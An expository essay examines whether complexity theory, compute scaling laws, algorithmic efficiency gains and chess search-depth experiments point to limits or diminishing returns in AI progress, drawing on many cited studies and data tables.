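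Even before AlphaFold 2, there was good reason to doubt that natural proteins were worst cases. Many fold within seconds. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson (2005) doubted that protein folding or any other physical process could solve NP-complete problems efficiently. If he is right, the proteins that fold reliably in cells must be comparatively easy instances, probably because evolution eliminated chains that got stuck.

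The example is weaker evidence about self-improving AI. In his main argument, Naam used chemistry as an analogy for designing minds, and success with proteins does not show that the problem of designing minds has similar structure to exploit. AlphaFold 2 also learned from a large archive of correct answers, and nobody has an archive of minds more capable than our own.

### How much a complexity class tells us

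A post on the forum LessWrong summarizing Branwen's essay originally claimed that a problem's complexity class is almost no evidence about whether an AI could solve it. Commenters who agreed that complexity theory does not rule out general AI still thought this went too far. One pointed out that the n·log n cost of sorting is strong evidence that sorting is easy, and that the apparent lack of any polynomial-time method for simulating quantum systems is strong evidence that simulating them is hard. Another thought complexity classes help identify approaches that will not work, such as trying to reach general AI just by applying lots of compute to naive probability calculations over a large network of variables. The post's author withdrew the strong claim and defended a weaker one, that the class is some evidence but usually not enough.

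The weaker claim is more convincing. Aaronson grants that an algorithm taking 1.0000001ⁿ steps would beat one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰ at any practical size, but notes that such cases are rare. Most problems in P that people care about can be solved in linear, quadratic or cubic time, while most of those outside P take cⁿ steps by any known method, with c well above 1. A problem's complexity class is a reasonable first guess about its difficulty, which people should revise when they know where the instances come from. Instances that come from evolution or road maps, for example, tend to have structure that a solver can use.

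The view is weakest in cryptography, where designers deliberately make problems hard. They try to make typical keys as hard to find as the worst ones, and to remove any structure that would help an attacker. An attacker also cannot use a key that is only approximately right. Constant-factor speedups don't help much either. If the best attack is to try every key, each extra bit of key length doubles the work, so a defender can cancel out a millionfold speed advantage by adding 20 bits.

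*10 quick takes about AGI* says that even a superintelligence probably couldn't break some ciphers, but argues that this probably doesn't matter, because a machine that could take your computer apart atom by atom would not need to crack your bitcoin wallet. This argument assumes physical powers that the post does not show any machine could have. For an AI without them, a cipher it cannot break could be a serious obstacle.

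Whether a given cipher will hold is a separate question. Adams wrote that serious people mostly do not worry about AI making cryptography obsolete. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These weaknesses had been present all along in systems that people trusted, but the newer post-quantum standards rest on different mathematics and do not share them. The discovery therefore counts against particular ciphers rather than designed hardness in general.

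A few encryption methods don't rely on unproved conjectures. One is the one-time pad, which combines a message with a random key that is at least as long as the message and never reused. No amount of compute can break it, but the two sides must first share a secret key as long as everything they will send.

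## The view that exponentially growing compute buys steady gains

Other researchers rely on records of how performance has changed as computers became more powerful, rather than on theorems. These records mostly show diminishing returns to compute, but steady progress over time because the supply of compute has grown exponentially. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a score. If compute grows tenfold every five years, the score rises by 10 points every five years for as long as that growth lasts.

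### Five fields over several decades

Thompson and colleagues collected the most wide-ranging evidence. In each of five fields they matched records of performance with the computing power behind them, and fitted a line of the form

performance = a + b · log₁₀(computing power)

so that b is the gain from a tenfold increase.

| Field | Measure of performance | Data points | Gain from 10 times more computing | Variation explained |
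|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 31 | 242 points | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 104 | 246 points | 49% |
| Weather | Error in temperature forecasts three days ahead | 22 | 0.33°F less error | 94% |
| Protein structure | Match to the true shape, from 0 to 100 | 5 | 6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil exploration at BP | Share of wells that are not dry | 33 | 43 percentage points | 85% |

The last column gives the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for. It is between 73% and 92% for forecasts four to seven days ahead.

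Some of the data are sparse. The researchers read about 200 papers on protein structure but could work out the computing power used in only five. They meant to study four oil companies but dropped two for lack of data, and a third, Chevron, because its recorded success rate kept jumping between 0 and 100%.

Weather forecasting fits this view best. Forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the size of the blocks in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computing. The US forecasting agency increased its computing power by about 51% a year, or tenfold every five and a half years. If each tenfold increase cut the error in three-day forecasts by a third of a degree, the error would have fallen by about 2.7°F between 1972 and 2017. It fell by 2.8°F, from 5.8°F to 3.0°F.

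Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws to the same data, with exponents between 0.02 and 0.11, so a tenfold increase in computing improves the result by only about 5% to 29%. With exponents this small, a power law and a logarithm are hard to tell apart over the range of the data. Economists estimate much larger exponents, 0.25 to 0.4, for the effect of ordinary capital, such as machinery, on national output. Computing has still mattered a great deal because its supply grew so much faster than that of ordinary capital.

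### Separating compute from better methods

As in chess, other things besides hardware improved in these fields. Forecasters, for instance, gained satellites as well as supercomputers. Any two quantities that rise steadily over the same years will be correlated, so although computing power explains 94% of the variation in forecasts, it may not have caused 94% of the improvement.

Thompson and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that computing caused gains. Engineers test this directly, for example by letting a one-hour forecast run for two hours to see whether it improves. The owners of these systems have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on larger machines, which they would be unlikely to have done without results. This is good evidence that computing helps, but it doesn't establish how much.

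A stricter test in the paper's appendix compares changes from one data point to the next, which removes the shared upward trend. In this test, a tenfold increase in computing is associated with a gain of 93 Elo points in chess rather than 242, and the margin of error includes zero. BP's gain halves to 22 percentage points. The gains for Go (209 points) and three-day weather forecasts (0.21°F) stay fairly close to the original estimates, but longer forecasts show no clear effect. The test may be too strict, since programmers can take years to make full use of new hardware.

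Rosetta@home, which predicts protein shapes on volunteers' computers, tested the effect of computing alone by running the same software with more attempts at each protein. According to the regression coefficients, ten times more computing improved the match between predicted and actual shapes by 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100, against 6.7 points in the comparison between different programs. (The paper's text puts the gains at 3% to 8%, which does not agree with its coefficients.) Making more attempts with an old program is only one way to use computing, and probably a poor one. The 6.7 points are better understood as the combined gain from more computing and programs redesigned to exploit it, which is much as Thompson and colleagues describe their findings.

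Studies of language models have the same difficulty. In 2024 the research institute Epoch AI fitted a regression to hundreds of models and attributed 60% to 95% of their improvement to more compute and data, and the rest to better algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that developers decide how much compute and data to use after seeing how well their algorithms work. If developers with better algorithms also use more data, the regression attributes some of the algorithms' effect to data. If better algorithms let developers use less data, the regression overstates the algorithms' effect. Whitfill simulated algorithms improving by 45% a year, and the regression estimated 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second. The exact figures depend on Whitfill's assumptions, but an error in either direction is plausible.

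### Scaling laws for language models

Researchers can avoid this problem by training many models in the same way and varying only their size, data and compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues did this in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), using models with up to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They measured each model's loss on text not used in training. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability of the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better, but even a perfect model would score zero only if the text were perfectly predictable.

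When they divided compute well between model size and data, loss followed a power law:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C is training compute and C₀ is a constant, about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Ten times more compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times more compute. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend flattening, but noted that it must do so before the loss reaches zero.

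Two years later, DeepMind researchers published a revised formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model they trained:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and compute is roughly 6ND. The new term E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that under this formula, halving the loss above E takes about 90 times more compute, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.15.

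The figures of 90 and a million differ mostly because the first is the increase in compute needed to halve the loss above a floor, and the second is the increase needed to halve the total loss. For a model with a loss of 2.4 and an assumed floor of 1.7, 90 times more compute halves the 0.7 above the floor under the Chinchilla formula, giving a loss of 2.05. The 2020 formula gives a fairly close result, with the total loss falling by a fifth to about 1.9. Under the Chinchilla formula, no amount of compute could halve the total loss to 1.2, because that is below the floor.

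The exponents are uncertain. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that leaving out the floor can make an exponent look less than half its true size. Including a floor does not guarantee good forecasts. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on training runs larger than those used to fit it, and the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened.

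### Why a small fall in loss can matter

Loss is an average over all tokens, and few of them test any particular skill. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and a model that learns arithmetic raises its probability for those tokens from 1% to 90%. The model would go from almost never getting sums right to nearly always getting them right, but its average loss would fall by only 0.0045, which would be hard to notice on a chart.

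Small improvements also compound over the tokens of a long answer, as they do over the steps of a long task. Fogelson and colleagues put the chance of getting all T tokens right at about e^(−LT), where L is the loss above the floor and mistakes are assumed to be independent. For a 50-token answer, that chance is 0.7% when L is 0.1. Halving L three times raises it to 8%, then 29%, then 54%. Each halving takes the same 90-fold increase in compute, but the chance of a fully correct answer stays near zero at first and then rises rapidly.

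Once mistakes are rare, halving the loss therefore roughly doubles the length of task that a model can complete. But lower loss from added training compute isn't enough to explain recent progress. If training compute grows fivefold a year, an exponent of 0.15 implies that the tasks a model can complete get about 28% longer each year. In the 2025 data that Sinha and colleagues cite, the length of software tasks the best models could complete was doubling every seven months, so it more than tripled in a year. Most of that growth must have come from something else, such as better methods or longer reasoning.

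Loss also predicts ability imperfectly. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews research in which loss predicted performance well overall, but also a 2023 study in which models with identical loss had different accuracy on tasks.

### The pessimistic reading

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, emphasizes how much compute the same laws require for each gain. *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so under the 2020 formula, compute grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Methods that computer scientists consider practical rarely involve powers above 3. GPT-3 took about 70 times more compute than GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times more than GPT-3. Ord argues that in most fields, people would see such a steep rise in resources for each visible improvement as a sign that an approach was failing. Ord told the 80,000 Hours podcast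 that the laws describe "a pretty bad scaling relationship" that holds over a very wide range.

The 20th-power figure depends on counting the unpredictable part of text as inaccuracy. If accuracy is instead defined as one divided by the loss above that unpredictable floor, the Chinchilla formula implies that compute grows as roughly the 6.5th power of accuracy. That is still steep, so Ord's basic point holds. But neither number measures what the improvement is worth. Ord accepts this, and adds that even very poor scaling could be a good investment if it led to systems that could do more than half of all human work.

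Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, claims more specifically that each tenfold increase in compute now adds only 1 to 2 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The figure comes from an S-shaped curve anchored to two models, with a ceiling near 95%, so the curve's shape guaranteed that gains would shrink. Shukla also gives gains of about 12 points per tenfold increase at 10²⁵ FLOP, 3 points at 10²⁶ and less than 1 beyond 10²⁷, so the 1 to 2 point figure applies to only one stretch of the curve. Shukla also uses 0.34 as the exponent for compute, although in the Chinchilla paper it is the exponent for model size.

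A larger dataset gives a different result. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between late 2022 and March 2025, excluding those that reason at length before answering. Corrected for guessing, the top score rose from 30% for Llama 2 70B to 85% for GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times more compute, a gain of about 15 points for each tenfold increase. GPT-4.5's compute is an outside estimate, and if it is too high, the gain per tenfold increase was larger.

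Because percentage scores flatten near the top, Mertens and colleagues measured the odds of a right answer instead. They found that these odds multiply by about 2.2 with each tenfold increase in compute, after allowing for the developer and the release date. With successive tenfold increases, a model that starts at 30% would score 49%, 68%, 82%, 91%, 96% and 98%. The last step adds only 2 points, but it halves the number of mistakes, as the step before it did. Steady improvement therefore produces gains of only 1 to 2 points near the top of an exam.

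One sign of a real slowdown in the dataset is that a tenfold increase in compute multiplied the odds by only about 1.6 among the larger models from major developers, compared with 3.0 among the smaller ones. Some of this difference may come from errors in the compute estimates, which make any relationship look weaker and are probably worst for the largest models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, but their regression is also open to Whitfill's objection.

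### What has to keep growing

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, includes an index that combines many tests of AI ability. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the top score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year. Training compute kept growing exponentially over the same period, so the steady rise fits this view. But models without reasoning gained only 6 points a year, so the rate of gain depends on methods as well as on compute.

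The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with more chips, better chips and longer training runs. All three have limits. Training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects this to stop around 2027, when they reach nine months. Beyond that point, a developer would probably do better to start later with improved chips and methods. The computing power of all AI chips sold grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a company can outgrow it only by taking a larger share. If spending stopped growing altogether, developers would still get the 49% a year by which chips improve for the same money. These figures give a rough idea of how much progress could slow:

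| Situation | Yearly growth in training compute | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Recent trend continues | 5 times | 1.4 years |
| Training runs stop getting longer | 3.6 times | 1.8 years |
| Compute grows only as fast as chip sales | 2.5 times | 2.5 years |
| Spending stops growing | 1.49 times | 5.8 years |

If returns are logarithmic, the gains from compute in the last row would arrive at about a quarter of the recent pace.

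Data centres and their power supplies also take time to build. The largest AI data centres are approaching a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and a site of that size takes about two years to build. The largest known one, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. That would be a 2.5-fold increase in about 14 months, well short of the trend of fivefold a year, so developers who want to keep up with the trend may have to spread training over several sites.

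Epoch AI's dashboard describes the trends as likely to continue through 2030, but money could become the tightest limit. The cost of training a leading model has been rising 3.5-fold a year. The top companies have been able to expand quickly because others still hold most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI points out that these companies could hold a much larger share within a few years, and their expansion would then depend on growth in total chip production.

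Yearly capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion. For chip sales to keep growing 2.5-fold a year while chips improve by 49% a year, spending has to rise by about two-thirds annually. After five years, it would be around $13 trillion a year, more than a tenth of the world economy's current output. Investors will pay for that only if AI revenue grows at about the same rate, regardless of how much loss or exam scores improve.

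## The view that better algorithms matter more than added compute

If spending on chips grows more slowly, developers will have to get more out of the chips they have. Some people think better algorithms have already contributed more to progress than added compute has. In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology wrote that in many areas, gains from algorithms had vastly exceeded gains from faster processors. Sherry and Thompson (2021) point out in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* that the council's data covered only one kind of program, linear solvers.

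### Moving along the cost curve and bending it

Added compute lets the same algorithm solve larger problems, while a better algorithm reduces the compute needed for a problem of a given size. Some improvements reduce it by a constant factor, so making a program twice as fast has the same effect as doubling the hardware. Others slow the rate at which the required compute grows with problem size. The reduction is then greater for larger problems, so no fixed increase in hardware can match it once problems are large enough.

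Suppose researchers replace a method that takes 2ⁿ steps with one that takes 1.5ⁿ. The new method is (4/3)ⁿ times faster, which is about 18 times at n = 10, 1,000 times at n = 24 and 3 trillion times at n = 100. Hardware that runs 1,000 times faster gives the same 1,000-fold speedup at every n.

| Largest size solvable before | With 1,000 times more compute | With the 1.5ⁿ method | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
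| 10 | 20 | 17 | 34 |
| 14 | 24 | 24 | 41 |
| 50 | 60 | 85 | 102 |
| 100 | 110 | 171 | 188 |

Added hardware increases the solvable problem size more than the better method does only if the old method could not get past a size of about 14. The better method is still exponential, but each extra unit of size takes 50% more compute instead of 100% more.

Polynomial methods can also improve dramatically. One example is finding the run of consecutive days with the largest total in a list of daily gains and losses. The obvious method adds up every possible run, which takes about n³ steps for a list of n days. A better one goes through the list once, because the best run ending today is either today alone or today added to the best run ending yesterday. For a list of a million entries, that is a trillion times less work. At a billion steps a second, the running time falls from 32 years to a thousandth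 of a second. The Computing Community Consortium (2024), a US body that promotes computing research, compares this trillionfold gain with a hardware gain of about 30,000-fold over thirty years.

### How often algorithms beat hardware

Few problems yield this much. Sherry and Thompson used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 "algorithm families", each a set of methods for the same problem. They counted a new method as an improvement only if it lowered the growth rate of the worst-case cost. Just under half the families barely improved. At the other extreme, 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, typically because somebody found a polynomial method for a problem that had only an exponential one. Overall, the comparison with hardware depends on the size of the problem:

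| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

For the median algorithm family, algorithm improvements outpace hardware improvements only when a problem has about a trillion items. The council's claim therefore holds for a large minority of problems, mostly ones with a lot of data, but not for the typical problem of moderate size. Algorithms also improve in rare, large jumps, which makes their progress harder to plan around than Moore's law. Researchers improved 34% of the known families in the 1970s but a smaller share in later decades, perhaps because some methods are already as good as they can be.

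An algorithm with a lower growth rate can have so much overhead that nobody uses it, as happened with the theoretically fastest ways of multiplying matrices. Sherry and Thompson checked for this by counting the steps in 65% of the algorithm families and found almost no systematic overhead. A larger limitation is that their measure counts only improvements in worst-case guarantees, so it excludes, for example, the programs that solved the 85,900-city tour.

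In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) examined practical performance in satisfiability, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Grace concluded that algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as hardware, which makes them important but not dominant. Chess programs, for instance, had gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and noisy estimates were consistent with half of that gain coming from hardware.

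Some of the fastest rates of improvement in the study come from problems that people singled out because solvers had already improved on them. Certain solvers for integer programming, a kind of planning problem with whole-number quantities, roughly doubled in speed every year. The gain in satisfiability competitions was only 5% to 15% a year, but I would trust that figure more because the competitions fix their problems before anyone knows the results.

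### The time leap contest

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, separated the effects of hardware and software by running old satisfiability solvers on a new computer and new solvers on a Pentium III from 1999. Three solvers from each era had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number solved and, in brackets, the number that at least one of the three solved.

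| | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996 to 2003 | 53 (87) | 80 (124) |
| Solvers from 2016 to 2019 | 94 (124) | 191 (198) |

New solvers on the old machine did slightly better on average than old solvers on the new machine, and the two combinations tied on the combined count. New hardware alone raised the average number of problems solved by 27 and new software alone raised it by 41, while the two together raised it by 138. Since each added much more when combined with the other, asking which mattered more makes limited sense.

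Individual solvers also differed widely from the averages. Twenty years of hardware progress let Grasp, a solver from 1996, solve only three more problems, while siege, from 2003, solved 56 more. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 solver race, came last of the three new solvers on the old machine, possibly because its developers had tuned it for modern ones. Fichte and colleagues chose problems that were within reach of both teams, and they warn that other problems or solvers might give a different result. Developers had also tuned solvers on this problem set, which may favour the newer programs.

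### Estimates for language models

For language models, researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach the same performance. The best-known figure, a threefold fall each year, comes from Epoch AI's 2024 regression. Whitfill's objection, that developers with better algorithms also choose different amounts of data and compute, applies to this figure.

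Later estimates measure different things and are further apart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale by assuming that a model's score follows an S-curve in the gap between its ability and the benchmark's difficulty. Its main method puts algorithmic progress at about 6-fold a year, and two alternatives give 10-fold and 20-fold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute anyone has used to match a given level of ability. Developers who are catching up can train on the output of larger models, and the compute used to build those larger models is normally left out. *The Price of Progress* (2025) examines the cost of running models and finds an improvement of about 3-fold a year after removing the effects of competition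 and cheaper hardware.

Anson Ho reviews this work in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess is that better algorithms cut the training compute required 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Over five years, a 3-fold annual rate would cut the compute required by a factor of 243, and a 10-fold rate by a factor of 100,000.

These numbers reflect some real progress. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on a range of tests. But it is unclear where such large gains come from. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 are nearly six years apart, so a 10-fold yearly rate implies a millionfold gain in efficiency between them. Ho notes that the two designs are not different enough to make that plausible.

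### Gains that appear only at large scale

A few changes to the algorithm may become more valuable as compute grows. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) first took a small modern language model, swapped out its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but the measured total was 7.9-fold because the improvements partly overlapped.

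They then trained models of several sizes using the transformer, a design introduced in 2017 and now standard, and the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time. The transformer's loss fell more steeply as compute increased. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

The widening gap follows from the scaling laws. If loss above the floor falls as C^(−a) for the old design and C^(−b) for the new one, the old design needs compute proportional to C^(b/a) to match the new design at compute C. The advantage therefore grows as C^(b/a − 1). If b is 20% larger than a, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 1.6.

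Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to about 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023. At that scale, the switch to transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain, and the Chinchilla paper's recipe for dividing compute between model size and data accounts for another 3.7-fold. The total gain, including other changes, is 3,360-fold, and these two changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total may be only 20-fold, less than the gain from hardware over a decade.

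The measured rate of progress can be steady without a steady flow of new ideas. If a developer trains the same kind of transformer every year with a growing budget, its efficiency seems to improve by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but does not improve at all compared with an ordinary transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the apparent gains would have been much smaller without growth in compute.

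The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures are extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond the data, and a small error in the exponents would change them a lot. Epoch AI had looked for changes in the exponents in a 2024 study and judged them negligible, but it used records of other people's models rather than controlled experiments.

There is also evidence of progress that growing budgets cannot explain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so this gain excludes the switch to that architecture. Some of the saving may come from software that keeps chips busier, which shortens training without reducing the number of operations.

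Better data is the other likely source of efficiency gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained combinations of published model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer designs improved it 3.7-fold. Together they improved it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates a similar gain of 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed.

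Patel and Han caution that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from almost everything. They also think efficiency is the wrong measure of the newer designs' contribution. Large training runs used to become unstable or run out of memory, and much of the design work went into fixing these problems so that developers could use more compute.

### Finding algorithms takes compute

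Grace found that algorithms and hardware improve at similar rates, which is odd if the two are independent. In *Why does hardware grow like algorithms* on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that researchers may always have plenty of decent ideas but lack the computing power to try most of them. Better hardware lets them test more ideas, some of which work. If so, some of the progress credited to algorithms is due to compute.

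AI companies behave as though experiments matter. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024, OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs. The estimate doesn't show how much slower OpenAI's progress would have been with fewer experiments.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated the compute used to develop 36 innovations in the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, by adding up the compute in the papers that introduced them. The transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations to develop, because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. Researchers limited to the compute that trained GPT-2, or to eight Nvidia H100 chips, could have developed about half of the 36.

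That is good evidence that finding an idea can take little compute, but it understates how much a research programme needs. The papers leave out most failed experiments, as well as later work confirming that an idea works in larger models. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Ho said that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that some ideas look poor in small models and would help only in large ones. In both cases, researchers have to run the large experiment to find out. Among the innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year.

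It is still unclear whether more or better researchers could make up for a shortage of compute, and the answer strongly affects forecasts about automated AI research. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, which measures how readily one can replace the other. They used data on how four AI companies changed their mix of staff and compute between 2014 and 2024, as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for missing compute, while at 0 they contribute nothing unless compute grows too.

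Whitfill and Wu found an elasticity of 2.58 when they counted raw compute, and about zero when they counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The results differ because the largest models grew faster than chips got cheaper, so the price of a full-sized experiment rose while the price of an operation fell. Both results rest on 27 yearly observations and on the assumption that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in which the ratio is nine to one.

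## Does strength in games keep rising as search gets deeper?

The effect of added compute is easier to isolate in games than in most subjects. Researchers can play a program against a copy of itself that has more time to search, so any difference in results comes from the extra compute, not better programming.

### How a program looks ahead

A chess program builds a game tree from its own legal moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on. Each level of the tree is one move by one side, called a ply. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an average of 40 moves per player and roughly 30 legal moves in each position, though other writers estimate closer to 35. With 35 moves at each of 80 plies, the full tree has more than 10¹²³ branches. The program therefore stops at a chosen depth and scores the positions there with an evaluation function.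 In older programs, this is a formula that adds up features such as extra pieces, mobility and king safety.

The program then carries the scores back up the tree. At its own turns it takes the move with the highest score, and at the opponent's turns it assumes the opponent will take the move with the lowest. Suppose it is choosing between moves A and B. The opponent has two replies to A, which lead to scores of 3 and 5, so A is worth 3. If the first reply to B leads to a score of −1, B is worth at most −1, and the program can reject it without looking at the other replies.

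Programmers call this shortcut alpha-beta pruning. It gives the same answer as a full search, but the saving depends on the order in which the program tries moves. One good reply is enough to reject a bad move, so a program that always tried the best move first would need to consider every option at only about half the plies. With b moves per position, it would examine about 2·b^(d/2) positions to search to depth d, instead of bᵈ. For 35 moves and 8 plies, that is 3 million positions instead of 2.25 trillion.

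The work still grows exponentially with depth. In a full search, each extra ply takes 35 times as much work, so a thousand times as much compute adds log(1,000)/log(35), or 1.9, plies. With ideal pruning, each extra ply takes √35, or 5.9, times as much work, so the same increase in compute adds 3.9 plies.

Modern programs reduce the work further by cutting the search short after moves that look poor, at the risk of overlooking a good one. *Useful data*, a collection of tests of Stockfish, the leading open-source chess program, lists how many positions the program examines from the start of the game. Stockfish 17 examines 3,634 positions to reach depth 10 and 3.8 million to reach depth 26, so examining about a thousand times as many positions adds 16 plies. These plies are nominal, because the program searches many lines less deeply. Most newer experiments therefore vary the time per move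 instead of the depth.

### Chess programs against themselves

The computer scientist Ken Thompson ran the first such experiment in 1982 with Belle, then the world computer chess champion. Versions that searched 3 to 8 plies played opponents that searched one ply deeper or shallower. Each extra ply added 246 Elo points on average, and the gains did not shrink with depth. If each extra ply took about 5.5 times as much work, as he and his colleague Joe Condon assumed, that is about 100 points for each doubling of compute.

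But each match had only 20 games. In *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, Heinz (2000) reviewed Ken Thompson's experiment and later ones like it, and concluded that none had enough games per match to measure the gains reliably. By Heinz's formula, a 20-game match with Belle's average result is consistent with a true gap of about 90 to more than 600 rating points. Heinz thought detecting diminishing returns would take at least 1,000 games per match, and played 14,650 games with the commercial program Fritz 6.

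| Search depths in plies | Elo gain from the extra ply | Deeper version won | Drawn | Deeper version lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 159 | 56% | 31% | 13% |
| 7 against 6 | 169 | 55% | 36% | 10% |
| 8 against 7 | 137 | 49% | 40% | 11% |
| 9 against 8 | 118 | 44% | 45% | 11% |
| 10 against 9 | 112 | 41% | 48% | 10% |
| 11 against 10 | 101 | 38% | 51% | 10% |
| 12 against 11 | 84 | 36% | 52% | 12% |

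The gains in the last four matches were smaller than those in the first three, with 95% confidence. Haworth (2003) recalculated the statistics and found somewhat stronger evidence than Heinz had reported. The deeper version lost about equally often at every depth, but at greater depths draws replaced many of its wins.

Stronger programs show the same pattern. In 2016 Andreas Strangmüller matched Komodo 9.3 against a copy with twice as much time, and repeated this for eight successive doublings with 3,000 games each. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Match Statistics*, the first doubling was worth 144 points and the last 51, while draws rose from 49% to 77%. rebel13.nl's *time odds matches* compared 11 programs in 2021, starting from about one second per move. Four of them cover most of the range:

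| Program | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 8 to 16 | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | +121 | +114 | +124 | +112 | 36–44% |
| Clover 2.4 | 3200 | +112 | +98 | +87 | +64 | 57–69% |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | +88 | +81 | +74 | +54 | 65–76% |
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | +38 | +35 | +15 | +24 | 83–89% |

Frequent draws make these gains hard to interpret. When 89% of games end in draws, a program that wins all the others scores only 55%, which corresponds to a lead of 38 points. Stockfish 14 with 16 seconds scored 53.4% against itself with 8 seconds, so it won about 9% of the games and lost 2%, or more than four wins for each loss. Fruit's gain of 112 points in the same test corresponds to about 3.5 wins for each loss. Extra time therefore gave Stockfish at least as large an advantage as Fruit in decisive games, but Stockfish had far fewer of them.

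Draws don't account for the whole decline. In the Komodo experiment, the version with more time won 7.7 games for each loss at the first doubling and 4.3 at the last. Guid and Bratko (2007) analysed more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that diminishing returns also depend on the quality of the evaluation function. This may partly explain the difference between Stockfish 11, which used a hand-written formula, and Stockfish 14, which uses a small neural network.

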